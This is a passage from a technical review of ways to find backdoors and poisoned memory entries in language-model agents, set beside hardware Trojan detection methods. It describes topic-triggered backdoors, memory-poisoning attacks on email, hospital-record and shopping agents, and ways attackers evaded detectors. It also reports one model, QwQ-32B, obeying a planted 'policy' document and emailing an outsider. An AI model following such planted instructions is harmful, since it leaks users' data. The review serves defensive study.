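The consulting firm Booz Allen ran a similar experiment in 2026 with five models, eight coding tasks and 27 trigger conditions. According to its *What's in America's Code*, refusals left only 1,016 of the 3,389 runs to score. Each pairing of model and trigger averaged fewer than eight scored runs, too few to say much about any single topic.

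The results also varied between models. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that a government persona in the prompt made code from DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 somewhat less secure, but code from Claude Opus 4.6 more secure. Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model, had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models. Booz Allen found no proof that anyone had inserted the flaws deliberately.

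CrowdStrike also considers deliberate sabotage unlikely. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training for this purpose had an unintended effect. The model may have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative, and then behaved worse in general when they appeared. This would be emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject changes a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* mentions a simpler possibility, that the model has seen less good code from regions like Tibet. CrowdStrike didn't test either explanation, and comparing responses across topics can't show why they differ.

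### Backdoors with a topic as the trigger

Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves can test whether a detection method finds it. Many of these methods assume that the trigger is a fixed piece of text.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their most successful search took about 24,000 random tokens, added each one to about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings, but the researchers had included it among the candidates. Three methods that construct a trigger from scratch never found the planted one. They produced strings that made the model misbehave without the backdoor.

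Some of these models criticise Elon Musk whenever he is the subject, under any name, so there is no trigger string to find. In the strongest version for each of six base models, 55–100% of answers about him were negative, compared with at most 3% without the trigger. Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in their collection, because a search through tokens can't find it unless the tester already suspects Musk. A tester with Musk on a list of topics would probably notice it within a few questions.

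A topic list may be able to reveal a backdoor without naming its exact trigger. One model's backdoor was trained on phrases referring to Joe Biden, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, in up to 97% of cases. The model had apparently learned a broader category of prominent US politicians. This makes a trained backdoor easier to find, though a condition written in memory may not extend to related names.

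Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, search for more than fixed strings. They use a language model to propose possible triggers for a backdoored text classifier and improve them based on the classifier's response. Retraining the classifier on these triggers cut the average attack success rate from 93% to 14%. The method covered inserted words and sentences, a biblical writing style and a sentence pattern, but no topics. It also needs the training data containing the poisoned examples.

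Das and colleagues planted biases about abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI, then tested two ways to remove a backdoor without first finding its trigger. One defence, CROW, retrains the suspect model to make its internal calculations more consistent from layer to layer. It left much of the strongest negative bias in place and lowered the model's general test scores. The other, CleanGen, compares the model's probability for each word with that of a trusted, clean model and replaces suspicious words. It worked better but requires the second model and twice the memory.

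Their results also show that a favourable bias would be hard to detect. The most successful positive backdoor lowered the negativity score only from 0.13 to 0.10 out of 1, a change that a tester could miss even when testing the right topic.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

If the tester has the original model that the suspect was made from, comparing the two can reveal a backdoor without a list of topics. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested this on versions of Qwen3.5-4B in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. In one version, questions about classical music trigger mentions of whales, which appeared in 79% of answers on that topic and 2% of others. Another version takes a negative view of Musk, as in *ToxScreen*.

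One method, Diff Mining, runs the original and fine-tuned models on ordinary texts and lists the words that fine-tuning made more likely. Another subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, finds the strongest directions of change in each layer, and translates them into words. Both methods rank about 72,600 words. For the classical-music backdoor, Diff Mining ranked a whale-related word first, and the best weight-based method ranked such a word fourth. For the Musk backdoor, the weight-based method did better, ranking a word of negative judgement twentieth.

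An attacker can evade either method. When Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the backdoored models to avoid the telltale words on ordinary prompts, Diff Mining no longer detected the backdoors, but the weight-based method still ranked the classical music backdoor third and the Musk backdoor first. In a test on a whale backdoor with a fixed trigger string, rearranging the model's internal units hid the change from the weight-based method without altering the model's behaviour, but Diff Mining still found the backdoor.

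These methods look for the behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried to find the trigger by examining which words the changed parts of the model had learned to respond to. A word for the trigger topic ranked first when the topic was Musk and second when it was classical music. However, these words also ranked highly in a harmless control model trained on the same questions with normal answers. The method therefore suggests topics, but a tester still has to ask the model about them and see whether its behaviour changes.

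Trying every word didn't work for these two backdoors. Petrowitsch and colleagues added each word to three harmless prompts and measured how much the first token of the answer changed. The best trigger word ranked 3,951st for classical music and 40,660th for Musk. One likely reason is that the whales appear only after the first sentence, so the first token reveals little. Adding a word to an unrelated prompt also doesn't make the conversation about that topic.

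These results come from one small model, with one training run per backdoor. The backdoor examples made up 20–50% of the training data, and a backdoor trained with a smaller share might be much harder to find.

### Using topic contrasts on an agent's memory

A memory screen can use CrowdStrike's design by giving an agent the same task on many topics. But if the model itself behaves differently on some topics, a difference between topics is no proof of a planted entry. The tester needs both topics with and without the memory store:

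effect of memory = (topic − neutral, with the store) − (topic − neutral, without it)

Suppose a coding agent writes vulnerable code in 27% of sessions about Tibet and 19% of neutral ones, a gap of 8 points. If both rates stay the same without the memory store, memory has no effect on the gap, and the cause lies in the model. If the Tibet rate falls to 19% without the store and the neutral rate doesn't change, memory accounts for all 8 points, and the tester has a reason to search the entries.

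Models often write vulnerable code even without a trigger, so CrowdStrike needed hundreds of responses to look for a moderate increase in how often they did. When testing for data theft, a single unexplained email is enough to justify a search.

The tester also has to choose the right topics. CrowdStrike acknowledges that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate. Tax and health are also fairly easy to anticipate as triggers for data theft, but the subjects on which a planted entry might bias an agent's advice are not.

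## Can a payload be found without making it fire?

A tester who can't make a payload fire can still look for the payload itself, or for small effects it has while dormant. Chip testers analyse the circuit or measure its power use. Memory auditors can read the stored text, compare entries, or examine the numbers inside the model.

### Circuitry that the tests never needed

If a Trojan has passed a chip's tests, some of the circuit's logic did not affect any test result. *DeTrust*, by Zhang, Yuan and Xu, uses a circuit small enough to check by hand to explain three methods that look for such logic. The circuit should output 1 only when its inputs *d*₁ and *d*₂ are both 1. A Trojan adds two trigger inputs, *t*₁ and *t*₂. When both are 1, the output copies *d*₂.

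| t₁t₂ | Output for d₁d₂ = 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The Trojan changes only one of the 16 results. When *t*₁ = *t*₂ = 1, *d*₁ = 0 and *d*₂ = 1, the output is 1 instead of 0. Tests that cover only the other 15 patterns would find nothing wrong.

Unused circuit identification (UCI) compares pairs of signals in which one depends on the other. If the two were equal in every test, the logic between them had no effect, and UCI flags it. Here the Trojan sits between the original result, *d*₁ AND *d*₂, and the final output. Those two signals were equal in all 15 tests, so UCI flags the place where the Trojan joins the circuit.

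VeriTrust looks for inputs that don't seem to affect the circuit's output. It treats the untested result as unknown and checks whether the other 15 can be explained without some of the inputs. All 15 fit *d*₁ AND *d*₂, so VeriTrust flags *t*₁ and *t*₂ as possible triggers.

Both methods also flag harmless logic that the tests missed. With no tests, they would flag every wire. A good set of rare-trigger tests is therefore useful even when it doesn't trigger the Trojan, because each added test may still clear some harmless logic.

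UCI's results depend on how the attacker builds the Trojan, and researchers have constructed Trojans that it misses. VeriTrust is less sensitive to how the Trojan is built, and it flagged every Trojan in the TrustHub collection.

### Inputs that rarely matter

FANCI, the third method, needs no tests. It calculates a control value for each input of a signal:

control value = patterns in which flipping the input changes the output / all patterns

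In the example, flipping *t*₁ changes the output only if *t*₂ = 1, *d*₁ = 0 and *d*₂ = 1. Since *t*₁ can be 0 or 1, this covers two of the 16 input patterns, so the control value of *t*₁ is 2/16 = 0.125. *t*₂ has the same value. The value is 6/16 = 0.375 for *d*₁ and 10/16 = 0.625 for *d*₂.

FANCI then combines the values, for example by taking their mean, which is 0.3125 here. Without the Trojan, *d*₁ and *d*₂ would each have a control value of 0.5, so the mean would also be 0.5. FANCI flags the output if the mean is below a cut-off the user chooses.

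In this type of circuit, each extra trigger input halves the control values of all the trigger inputs. With 16 trigger inputs, each would have a control value of about 0.000008. A longer trigger is harder to activate in testing, but its inputs stand out more in FANCI.

Harmless logic can also have low control values. If a circuit checks whether an 8-bit key equals 255, each bit of the key has a control value of only 2/256, or about 0.008. A high cut-off therefore produces many false alarms, while a low one may miss Trojans. FANCI flagged every Trojan in TrustHub when given a suitable cut-off.

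UCI, VeriTrust and FANCI all rely on triggers looking different from ordinary logic. Zhang and colleagues designed Trojans whose triggers resemble ordinary logic, and these evaded all three methods. Extended versions of VeriTrust and FANCI offer some protection but need much more computation.

### Power use

A Trojan can affect a chip's power use without triggering. Even when the full trigger almost never occurs, individual gates inside it switch much more often, and each switch draws current. A tester can compare the chip's current with that of a golden design.

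The difference can be far too small to measure. *MERS* (Huang, Bhunia and Mishra) gives the example of a shift of a few billionths of an amp or less in a total of tens of amps. Trojan-free chips of the same design also differ from each other. In one older manufacturing process, leakage power varied by a factor of 20.

MERS (Multiple Excitation of Rare Switching) adapts MERO to this problem. Where MERO counts how often a net has its rare value, MERS counts how often it switches to that value from one test vector to the next. The aim is to increase the Trojan's share of the activity:

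relative switching = extra switches caused by the Trojan / all switches in the golden design

Huang and colleagues simulated 1,000 eight-net Trojans in each of eight benchmark circuits. They measured sensitivity as the highest relative switching that a test set produced for each Trojan. MERS increased sensitivity by only 19% on average compared with 10,000 random vectors, because its tests also caused more switching in the rest of the circuit. Putting similar vectors next to each other reduced this background activity and raised the gain to 108%.

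Even so, the signals were small. In c2670 (1,010 nets), the average Trojan added at most 2.5% to the switching with random tests and 3.1% with the original MERS tests. In c7552 (3,720 nets), the figures were 0.5% and 0.9%. A Trojan of the same size in a modern chip would account for a much smaller share of the switching. The study counted switches in simulation rather than measuring current, so it doesn't show whether the difference would be visible among normal variations between chips.

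Power measurement is therefore most likely to miss very small Trojans. Tests that check the outputs have an advantage there, because a wrong output is just as easy to detect when only a few gates caused it.

### Unused memory entries

A tester could adapt UCI and FANCI to an agent's memory by listing the entries that ordinary sessions have never retrieved, or by calculating the share of sessions in which removing an entry changes what the agent does. That share would be close to zero for a dormant payload.

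Checks that flag rarely used entries would also flag the user's blood type or passport number, which can go unused for years in a store with no payload. Such entries are normal in a personal memory store, whereas logic that never affects the output is unusual in a chip. The checks could help an auditor decide which entries to read first, but they couldn't show which ones are malicious.

### Checks before storage

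The simplest way to check text before the agent stores it is to search it for words on a forbidden list. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, tested such a filter against planted entries that contain no command. The entries only claim that the agent has already carried out a safety check, so the agent skips the real one. With or without the filter, the attack succeeded in all 50 trials on an agent for hospital records and in about half of the trials on agents for question answering and shopping.

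Karamchandani and colleagues then built a filter called SENTINEL that also examines an entry's structure. One warning sign is a reference to more earlier runs than the store contains. SENTINEL cut the attack's success rate to 6% for question answering and to zero for the other two agents, and it rejected none of 326 harmless entries. However, its list of suspicious phrases came from the same templates that generated the attack. In a preliminary test with reworded entries, its structural check gave no significant protection.

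A language model can judge an entry's meaning as well as its wording. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) combines a model's judgement with keyword rules and other checks into a trust score. The paper reports that the threshold was difficult to set, because a strict one can block every entry and a lenient one misses subtle attacks. In one version, an entry's trust score also falls with age. That would lower the score of a payload that had been dormant for months, along with the scores of legitimate entries of the same age.

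Developers can also tell the agent not to store memories that come from outside content. In *Hidden in Memory*, an automatically refined instruction of this kind reduced storage of false conversational memories to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and to 6% for Kimi K2.6. When the researchers adapted the attack to the instruction, Claude and Gemini still stored none, but Kimi's rate rose to 65%.

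### Planted entries that look ordinary

Many filters check for signs of a command, such as a request to remember something. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks that contain such signs from attacks that don't. The second kind may look like a company policy, a fact about the user or a record of a successful task, and the agent stores it because it seems useful.

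Dash and colleagues tested four detectors designed for prompt injection, then retrained or adapted three of them for memory attacks. The table shows the results before and after this change.

| Detector | Found, with explicit signs | Found, without explicit signs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 52% / 48% | 18% / 47% | 0.3% / 5.3% |
| DataFilter | 29% / – | 11% / – | 53.3% / – |
| CommandSans | 68% / 73% | 28% / 43% | 45.0% / 8.7% |
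| PromptArmor | 84% / 74% | 43% / 42% | 1.0% / 2.7% |

No detector found even half of the attacks that lacked explicit signs. PromptArmor came close before it was adapted, and it raised few false alarms. But even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce more false alarms than real finds if nearly all memory stores are clean.

These detectors examined incoming text. Once the agent has followed a command to remember something, the store may contain only a plain statement about the user, without the command. Someone who reads the store later may therefore have less evidence than a filter had when the memory was written.

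Looking ordinary can also make a planted entry less effective. Dash and colleagues tested two agents, both using GPT-OSS-120B. In one of them, Hermes, memories planted by explicit or conditional commands influenced 86–93% of later sessions on a related subject. False policies and facts influenced 42%, and false records of past tasks influenced 35%. Hermes puts its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so these differences probably reflect how the model used the entries.

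False policies and facts, the hardest entries to recognise by reading, can also be hard to trigger. In OpenClaw, which searches its memory only when the model requests a search, they influenced 6% of related sessions. At that rate, a tester would need about 50 independent probe sessions for a 95% chance of seeing such an entry affect a session, compared with seven if the rate were 35%.

### Comparing entries with each other

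An LLM auditor is a model that inspects an agent's memories or outputs for anything harmful. According to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), dormant payloads easily get past such auditors because they look like normal text until something activates them.

A-MemGuard compares the reasoning that each related memory leads to and flags any memory whose reasoning differs from the majority. Suppose an agent retrieves five memories about importing patient records. If four lead it to check the data first and one leads it to skip the check, A-MemGuard flags that one. It stores flagged memories separately, as lessons about what to avoid.

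Liu and colleagues tested both defences against two older attacks. One plants entries that a special phrase retrieves. In the other, an ordinary user sends requests that the agent stores as examples. The table shows the attack success rates, first with GPT-5.4-mini and then with Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Attack and task | No defence | LLM auditor | A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special phrase, hospital records (eICU) | 100% / 63% | 100% / 47% | 65% / 12% |
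| Special phrase, hospital records (MIMIC-III) | 100% / 38% | 38% / 2% | 12% / 4% |
| Special phrase, question answering | 60% / 80% | 22% / 66% | 7% / 62% |
| Stored requests, hospital records (eICU) | 91% / 63% | 73% / 100% | 14% / 3% |
| Stored requests, hospital records (MIMIC-III) | 63% / 67% | 65% / 4% | 0% / 0% |
| Stored requests, question answering | 91% / 46% | 0% / 21% | 69% / 0% |

A-MemGuard usually did better than the auditor, but neither was reliable across tasks and models. The rise from 63% to 100% for Claude with an auditor may be partly due to a difference in samples, since the published percentages suggest that the 63% comes from only 24 cases and the defended results from 187.

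The comparison fails when planted entries form the majority. If three of the five memories lead the agent to skip the check, the two legitimate ones become the exceptions. Karamchandani and colleagues tested this with 13 false entries that supported each other. With A-MemGuard in place, the attack on the hospital agent still succeeded in all 50 trials with each of three models, even when an LLM made the comparisons. In the other two agents, A-MemGuard lowered the attack's success rate only from 52% to 46% and from 48% to 38%.

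Only the majority among the retrieved entries matters, and those entries can be a tiny part of the store. If an agent has 400 entries and retrieves ten at a time, six planted entries about tax could form a majority whenever the user raises the subject, although they make up only 1.5% of the store.

Legitimate entries on the same subject make a memory attack less likely to succeed, so a user who has never discussed that subject with the assistant lacks this protection. Sunil and colleagues attacked a hospital agent to make it return the wrong patient's records. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 62% of trials when the store was empty, but in only 7% when it already held six legitimate entries, two of them about the same patient.

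### The two scores in MemAudit

MemAudit, the method of Tan and colleagues that replays harmful events with individual entries removed, also compares entries with each other. It gives each entry two scores. The first measures the entry's influence on a harmful event:

influence = harm with the entry − harm without it

In the experiments, harm is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. MemAudit adds up each entry's scores over all the harmful events.

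The second score comes from a graph that connects entries on similar subjects. A language model trained to recognise contradictions compares connected entries, and each entry's score is

anomaly = sum over its neighbours of (contradiction × similarity)

Suppose one planted entry contradicts five honest ones, and each pair has a contradiction score of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.9. Each pair contributes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the planted entry scores 5 × 0.72 = 3.6, while each honest one scores 0.72. If there were five planted entries and each contradicted all five honest ones, all ten would score 3.6, and the scores would no longer distinguish planted entries from honest ones.

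MemAudit puts the influence and anomaly scores on a common scale, weights them 0.6 and 0.4, and removes the entries with the highest totals. Tan and colleagues tested it on question answering, where planted entries made up 20% of the store and caused wrong answers to questions containing the word "food", and on shopping, where they made up 15% and steered the agent towards one product. The table shows the attack success rate before and after the audit.

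| Task and model | Before | Influence only | Graph only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70% | 32% | 46% | 0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 34% | 32% | 0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70% | 28% | 49% | 10% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83% | 48% | 47% | 0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 46% | 45% | 0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80% | 46% | 50% | 0% |

A separate analysis in the same paper gives 0% instead of 10% for DeepSeek on question answering.

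Only the graph column applies to a payload that has never fired, because computing the influence score requires replaying a harmful event. Using the graph alone cut the attack success rate by 30–44%, which left it at more than half its original level. Deleting the same number of entries at random made almost no difference, which shows that contradictions give some indication of which entries are harmful.

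The combined results depend heavily on the weights. For question answering with GPT-4o, the attack success rate was 0% with a weight of 0.6 on influence, but 34% with a weight of 0.4 and 29% with a weight of 0.8. A weight of 0.6 was best in all six settings, but Tan and colleagues don't show that it would work for other attacks or other kinds of memory.

MemAudit also fails when there are too many planted entries. In question answering, the attack's success rate after the audit rose from zero to 40–70% when the share of planted entries increased from 20% to 25%. In shopping, it was 80–87% at a share of 24%. The planted entries supported each other, and removing one left others that could cause the same harm. Tan and colleagues suggest restoring an earlier copy of the memory. With a dormant payload, the owner would need a copy from before the entries were planted, which may have been months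 ago.

Contradictions are also a weak clue to the payload in the tax example. An instruction to forward messages about tax may not contradict anything else in the store, because few users tell an assistant not to forward such messages. Legitimate entries, however, contradict each other whenever a user moves house or changes diet.

### Repair without a known trigger

DREAM, the repair method of Liu and colleagues, needs neither a trigger nor a harmful event. It adds a little random noise to each entry's embedding and measures how the entry's position changes. Entries that score unusually low compared with the rest of the store become suspects, and DREAM reduces their weight over repeated rounds. Retrieval then uses

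retrieval score = weight × similarity to the user's message

An entry with a weight near zero stays in the store but rarely reaches the model. DREAM reduced the success rate of the same two attacks to 0–12% with GPT-5.4-mini and to at most 4% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents also answered more harmless questions correctly than without a defence. In the special-phrase experiment, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy on the eICU records rose from 71% to 85%.

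These results may not carry over to topic triggers. DREAM's score adds together three measures: how similar the noisy embedding is to the original, how much closer it is to the original than to the average of the store, and a "coherence" value. The coherence value is calculated from the first measure alone, so it adds no independent evidence. All three describe where an entry sits among the embeddings. An instruction to send tax summaries to the user's accountant and one to send them to a stranger could have nearly the same embedding.

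The rule for changing the weights could reduce the weight of legitimate notes that the user seldom needs, such as a passport number, along with that of dormant payloads. As the rule is written, an entry regains weight only if it passes the noise test and has proved useful in past tasks, and every other entry loses weight. With the settings that worked best on the hospital records, an unsuspicious entry with no record of usefulness would lose about a third of its weight each round.

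### Signals inside the model

Chip testers measure power because a dormant Trojan may affect it without changing any output. The closest equivalent in a language model is its internal activations. *Hidden in Memory* trained simple classifiers on the activations of six models. Researchers also call these classifiers probes, but they are unrelated to probe sessions.

The best classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.93–0.99, depending on the model. AUROC is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random malicious example than to a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. As few as 125 training documents were enough for an AUROC above 0.95.

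A classifier trained on one model didn't work directly on another. After a simple alignment of the two models' activations, the AUROC was only 0.48–0.54. A better alignment raised it to 0.74–0.85 for nearly all pairs of models, close to the 0.77–0.88 of classifiers trained on the target model in the same comparison. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which users of commercial assistants don't have.

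These classifiers detect whether a document contains an attack while the model is reading it, but they don't classify stored memories. The researchers believe the signal reflects how the model processes the attacker's request to save something. The stored entry usually contains the false memory but not that request, so the signal may be gone by the time an auditor examines the store.

The classifiers could therefore serve as another check before storage. To find payloads already in memory, someone would have to train new classifiers on sessions with and without planted entries in the model's context. Those sessions would need to include subjects unrelated to the entries, so that the classifiers learn to detect entries while they are dormant. *Hidden in Memory* didn't test this approach.

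### What reading and probing each miss

Reading works best when a payload is explicit, and probe sessions when it fires reliably and does something visible. The table compares the two methods for several kinds of planted entry.

| Planted entry | Reading the store | Running probe sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction that names its topic | Likely to find it | Likely to find it if a session raises the topic |
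| Instruction on a topic nobody thought to test | Can still find it | Misses it |
| Entry that rarely fires | Can still find it | Needs many sessions |
| False fact or policy that looks ordinary | Often misses it | Can find it if it causes a visible action |
| Slight bias in advice | Often misses it | Needs many comparisons |
| Several entries that are harmful only together | Misses it if the auditor reads them one at a time | Can find it if the software retrieves them together |

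An auditor who reads the entries doesn't need to guess the trigger or wait for the payload to fire. But neither method can distinguish a genuine note about the user's accountant from a false one.

Using both methods should find more payloads than either one alone. Suppose reading finds 42% of ordinary-looking entries, close to the best detection rates that Dash and colleagues measured for incoming text, and a set of probe sessions activates 57% of payloads. If the two methods miss entries independently, together they would find

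1 − 0.58 × 0.43 = 75%

The real figure would probably be lower, because entries that look ordinary also seem to fire less often, so both methods could miss the same ones.

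## Is screening needed if memory writes and outgoing actions are restricted?

To find a payload, a screen has to raise the topic that triggers it or recognise its text. If the agent never stores instructions from strangers, or can't send anything after reading them, the attacker's choice of topic doesn't matter.

### Four defences for an email assistant

Piet and colleagues tested four such restrictions on their simulated email assistant. Each blocks or hinders one of the three steps the attack needs.

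| Defence | What the software does | Step it targets |
|---|---|---|
| User messages only | Stores what the user writes, but not the assistant's replies or the results of tools | Storage |
| No untrusted writes | Stores nothing more in a session once the assistant has read or searched the inbox | Storage |
| Short entries | Limits each stored entry to 80 characters | Retrieval of the complete payload |
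| Information-flow control | Blocks all outgoing email once the session contains text from the inbox, or a memory that may derive from it | Sending |

The third defence relies on stored fragments being short. Eighty characters is less than a fifth of the average length of the successful attack emails that Piet and colleagues sampled, so a fragment that mentions tax may be retrieved without the one containing the attacker's instructions to the assistant.

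The automated search refined a new attack email against each defence. The table shows the attack success rates after 100 harmless sessions, with Gemini 3.1 Pro first and GPT-5-mini second. Without a defence, the rates were 80–100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15–85% for GPT-5-mini.

| Defence | Full history | Searchable chunks | Explicit list | Extracted facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User messages only | 5% / 0% | 5% / 0% | – | 10% / 0% |
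| No untrusted writes | 0% / 0% | 5% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 5% / 0% |
| Short entries | – | 30% / 15% | 85% / 0% | 20% / 0% |
| Information-flow control | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The dashes mark combinations that make no sense. Full history has no separate entries to shorten. With an explicit list, the agent writes the entries itself, so an attacker's email can influence them even if the software tries to accept only user messages.

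Limiting entries to 80 characters did not protect Gemini's explicit list, because a compact payload fits within that limit. The remaining 5% for untrusted writes is one success in 20 cases. Gemini also leaked data in one of 20 cases when it had no memory. A likely explanation is that the assistant reread the attacker's email, which was still in the inbox, during the sensitive session.

### What stops working

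Piet and colleagues also measured how often the assistant completed seven kinds of harmless task. These are the results for Gemini with searchable chunks, in percent.

| Task | No defence | User messages only | No untrusted writes | Short entries | Information-flow control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall what the user said | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Recall something from long ago | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
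| Recall the assistant's own suggestion | 95 | 25 | 95 | 85 | 95 |
| Recall something from a session that used the inbox | 100 | 100 | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| Send a reply that the user dictates | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Reply using a memory from an inbox session | 95 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Reply using memories from other sessions | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Arithmetic mean | 99 | 89 | 71 | 89 | 71 |
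| Harmonic mean | 99 | 70 | 0 | 88 | 0 |

The harmonic mean of the seven scores is

7 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₇)

For "user messages only", the harmonic mean of the seven scores is 7 / (1/25 + 6/100) = 70. "Short entries" has the same arithmetic mean but a harmonic mean of 88, because its losses are spread over several tasks. As any one score approaches zero, its reciprocal grows without limit and pulls the harmonic mean to zero, however good the other six are. A harmonic mean of zero therefore means that at least one kind of task has stopped working completely.

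With full history, Gemini's harmonic mean was zero even without a defence, because about a million tokens of newer text had pushed the old facts out of the context window.

One score for information-flow control looks too high. In the last kind of task, the assistant is supposed to read an email and then reply to it, so Piet and colleagues expected the policy to block the reply. The assistant still completed all of these tasks, perhaps because it didn't need to open the inbox first. If it had failed these tasks too, the arithmetic mean would be 56%, not 71%.

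How many tasks a restricted assistant can complete also depends on what people use it for. Piet and colleagues found no public data on this, so they made up three mixes of tasks. With their weights and the scores above, an assistant with information-flow control would complete 90% of tasks in the mix that mostly involves recall and 72% in the one with the most email. With "user messages only", the figures would be about 87% and 90%. Even the mix with the most email gives 30% of its weight to recalling facts from long ago, so someone who mainly wants help answering email would lose more with information-flow control.

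### How information-flow control works

Information-flow control labels data, tracks the labels as the data moves through a system, and uses them to decide which actions to allow. Piet and colleagues use two labels, clean and tainted, and four rules:

1. A session starts clean. It becomes tainted when the assistant reads or searches the inbox, or retrieves a tainted memory.
2. A tainted session stays tainted until it ends.
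3. Each new memory gets the current label of its session.
4. The software blocks every attempt to send email from a tainted session.

These rules stop a planted memory from making the assistant send the user's tax details to the attacker. The payload came from the inbox, so the session that stored it was already tainted, and by rule 3 so was the memory. Retrieving that memory taints the later session, and rule 4 allows only a clean session to send the details.

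This argument holds whatever the topic and however the model responds to the payload, but it requires a complete list of untrusted sources and of tools that can send data. If the assistant can open web addresses, and the developer forgets that an address can carry data, the payload could still get the assistant to send data out that way.

Taint can also spread much further than the attacker's text. If the memory is an explicit list that the model sees in full every time, a single tainted entry would block all outgoing email until someone deleted the entry. Everything the assistant stored in the meantime would be tainted too, including facts that came from the user.

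Being more selective is difficult because, according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), nobody can yet track labels precisely through a language model, so developers have to assume that its output carries the labels of all its inputs. In a system that summarises many chats at once, as ChatGPT's does, one tainted chat could taint the whole summary.

Ouyang and Hou (2026) try to limit this spread in *MemLineage* by estimating how strongly each retrieved memory influenced a new one. The new memory inherits the untrusted label only if an untrusted memory strongly influenced it. The agent can still recall memories with that label, but can't use them to justify a sensitive action such as a payment.

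In scripted tests, MemLineage stopped all three kinds of attack, including one in which the agent itself wrote the payload while summarising untrusted text. Checking only who had written each memory stopped just one. MemLineage's weak point is the threshold for counting a link as strong. In one experiment, the estimated influence was 0.9 for the first summary and fell by 30% with each further one. By the fifth, it was 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22, so with a threshold of 0.3, MemLineage would have lost track of the untrusted source.

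Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, also measured a large drawback to information-flow control. Their agent plans all its steps before it runs any tool, then checks the labels of everything the plan would use. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks and attacks, and on a version they extended to several sessions.

| Benchmark | Attack success rate with label checks | Tasks completed without label checks | Tasks completed with them |
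|---|---|---|---|
| Single session | 0.0% | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Several sessions | 0.2% | 62.5% | 35.3% |

The checks reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by nearly half, mostly because many legitimate actions depend on outside information. For example, an agent can't pay an invoice without using the account number on it. The checks reduced memory retrieval less. When a needed result was in the store, the agent retrieved it in later sessions 89.9% of the time with the checks and 95.4% without them.

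A partial remedy is to ask the user to approve an action that would otherwise be blocked. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) discusses this approach and ways to reduce the number of requests. In the tax example, the user would see that the assistant was trying to email a stranger after being asked only about a tax return. This protection would weaken if requests became so frequent that people approved them without reading them.

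### Judging each memory

A looser restriction lets the agent store outside information if a language model classifies it as safe. *When Agents Remember Too Much* tests this approach, called AM-Sentry, against its own attack, GhostWriter, which delivers payloads by email or calendar invitation. Across five memory systems and four models, undefended agents stored about 98% of the payloads, and about 60% later took effect.

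AM-Sentry checks memories before storage and again at retrieval. There are three versions of the storage check. In the middle one, a model scores each candidate's type and origin, and the software calculates

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

This version rejects candidates that don't seem useful or that score 0.6 or more. The score is the type score multiplied by one minus the origin score. An instruction has a type score of 1.0 and an untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2, so an instruction from a stranger scores 0.8 and is rejected. The same instruction from a client, whose emails have an origin score of 0.5, scores 0.5 and can pass. A stranger's false claim that a colleague has a new address can also pass, because contact details have a type score of only 0.1. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this version still admitted 70–84% of payloads.

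The strictest version uses a seven-point checklist and a second model that looks for signs that the attacker has manipulated the first. Combined with the retrieval check, it reduced the average attack success rate to below 12% for three models and to 20% for the small Llama 3.1 8B. The agents' answers about a simulated work week became only slightly less accurate.

However, the attacker in these tests didn't know about AM-Sentry. An informed attacker might do better, as the adapted attack on Kimi K2.6 did in *Hidden in Memory*.

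### Removing access to memory

Another option is to remove the tool that reads the memory. *Defense Effectiveness Across Architectural Layers* (Leong, 2026) tested this and five other defences on nine open models. The attack was a document, presented as company policy, that told the agent to copy its emails to an outside address. It succeeded in 88.6% of undefended runs. Four filters made no difference, and extra security rules in the system prompt reduced the rate only to 77.8%.

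Without the tool, the attack failed completely on eight of the nine models. On the ninth, QwQ-32B, its success rate rose from 0% to 100%. With its memory available, QwQ-32B had drafted an email to the attacker but not sent it, because the user had asked only for a draft. When it couldn't read its memory, it found the attacker's original document in the company's files, treated it as an official instruction and sent the email. Information-flow control would prevent this if it treated the company's files as an untrusted source.

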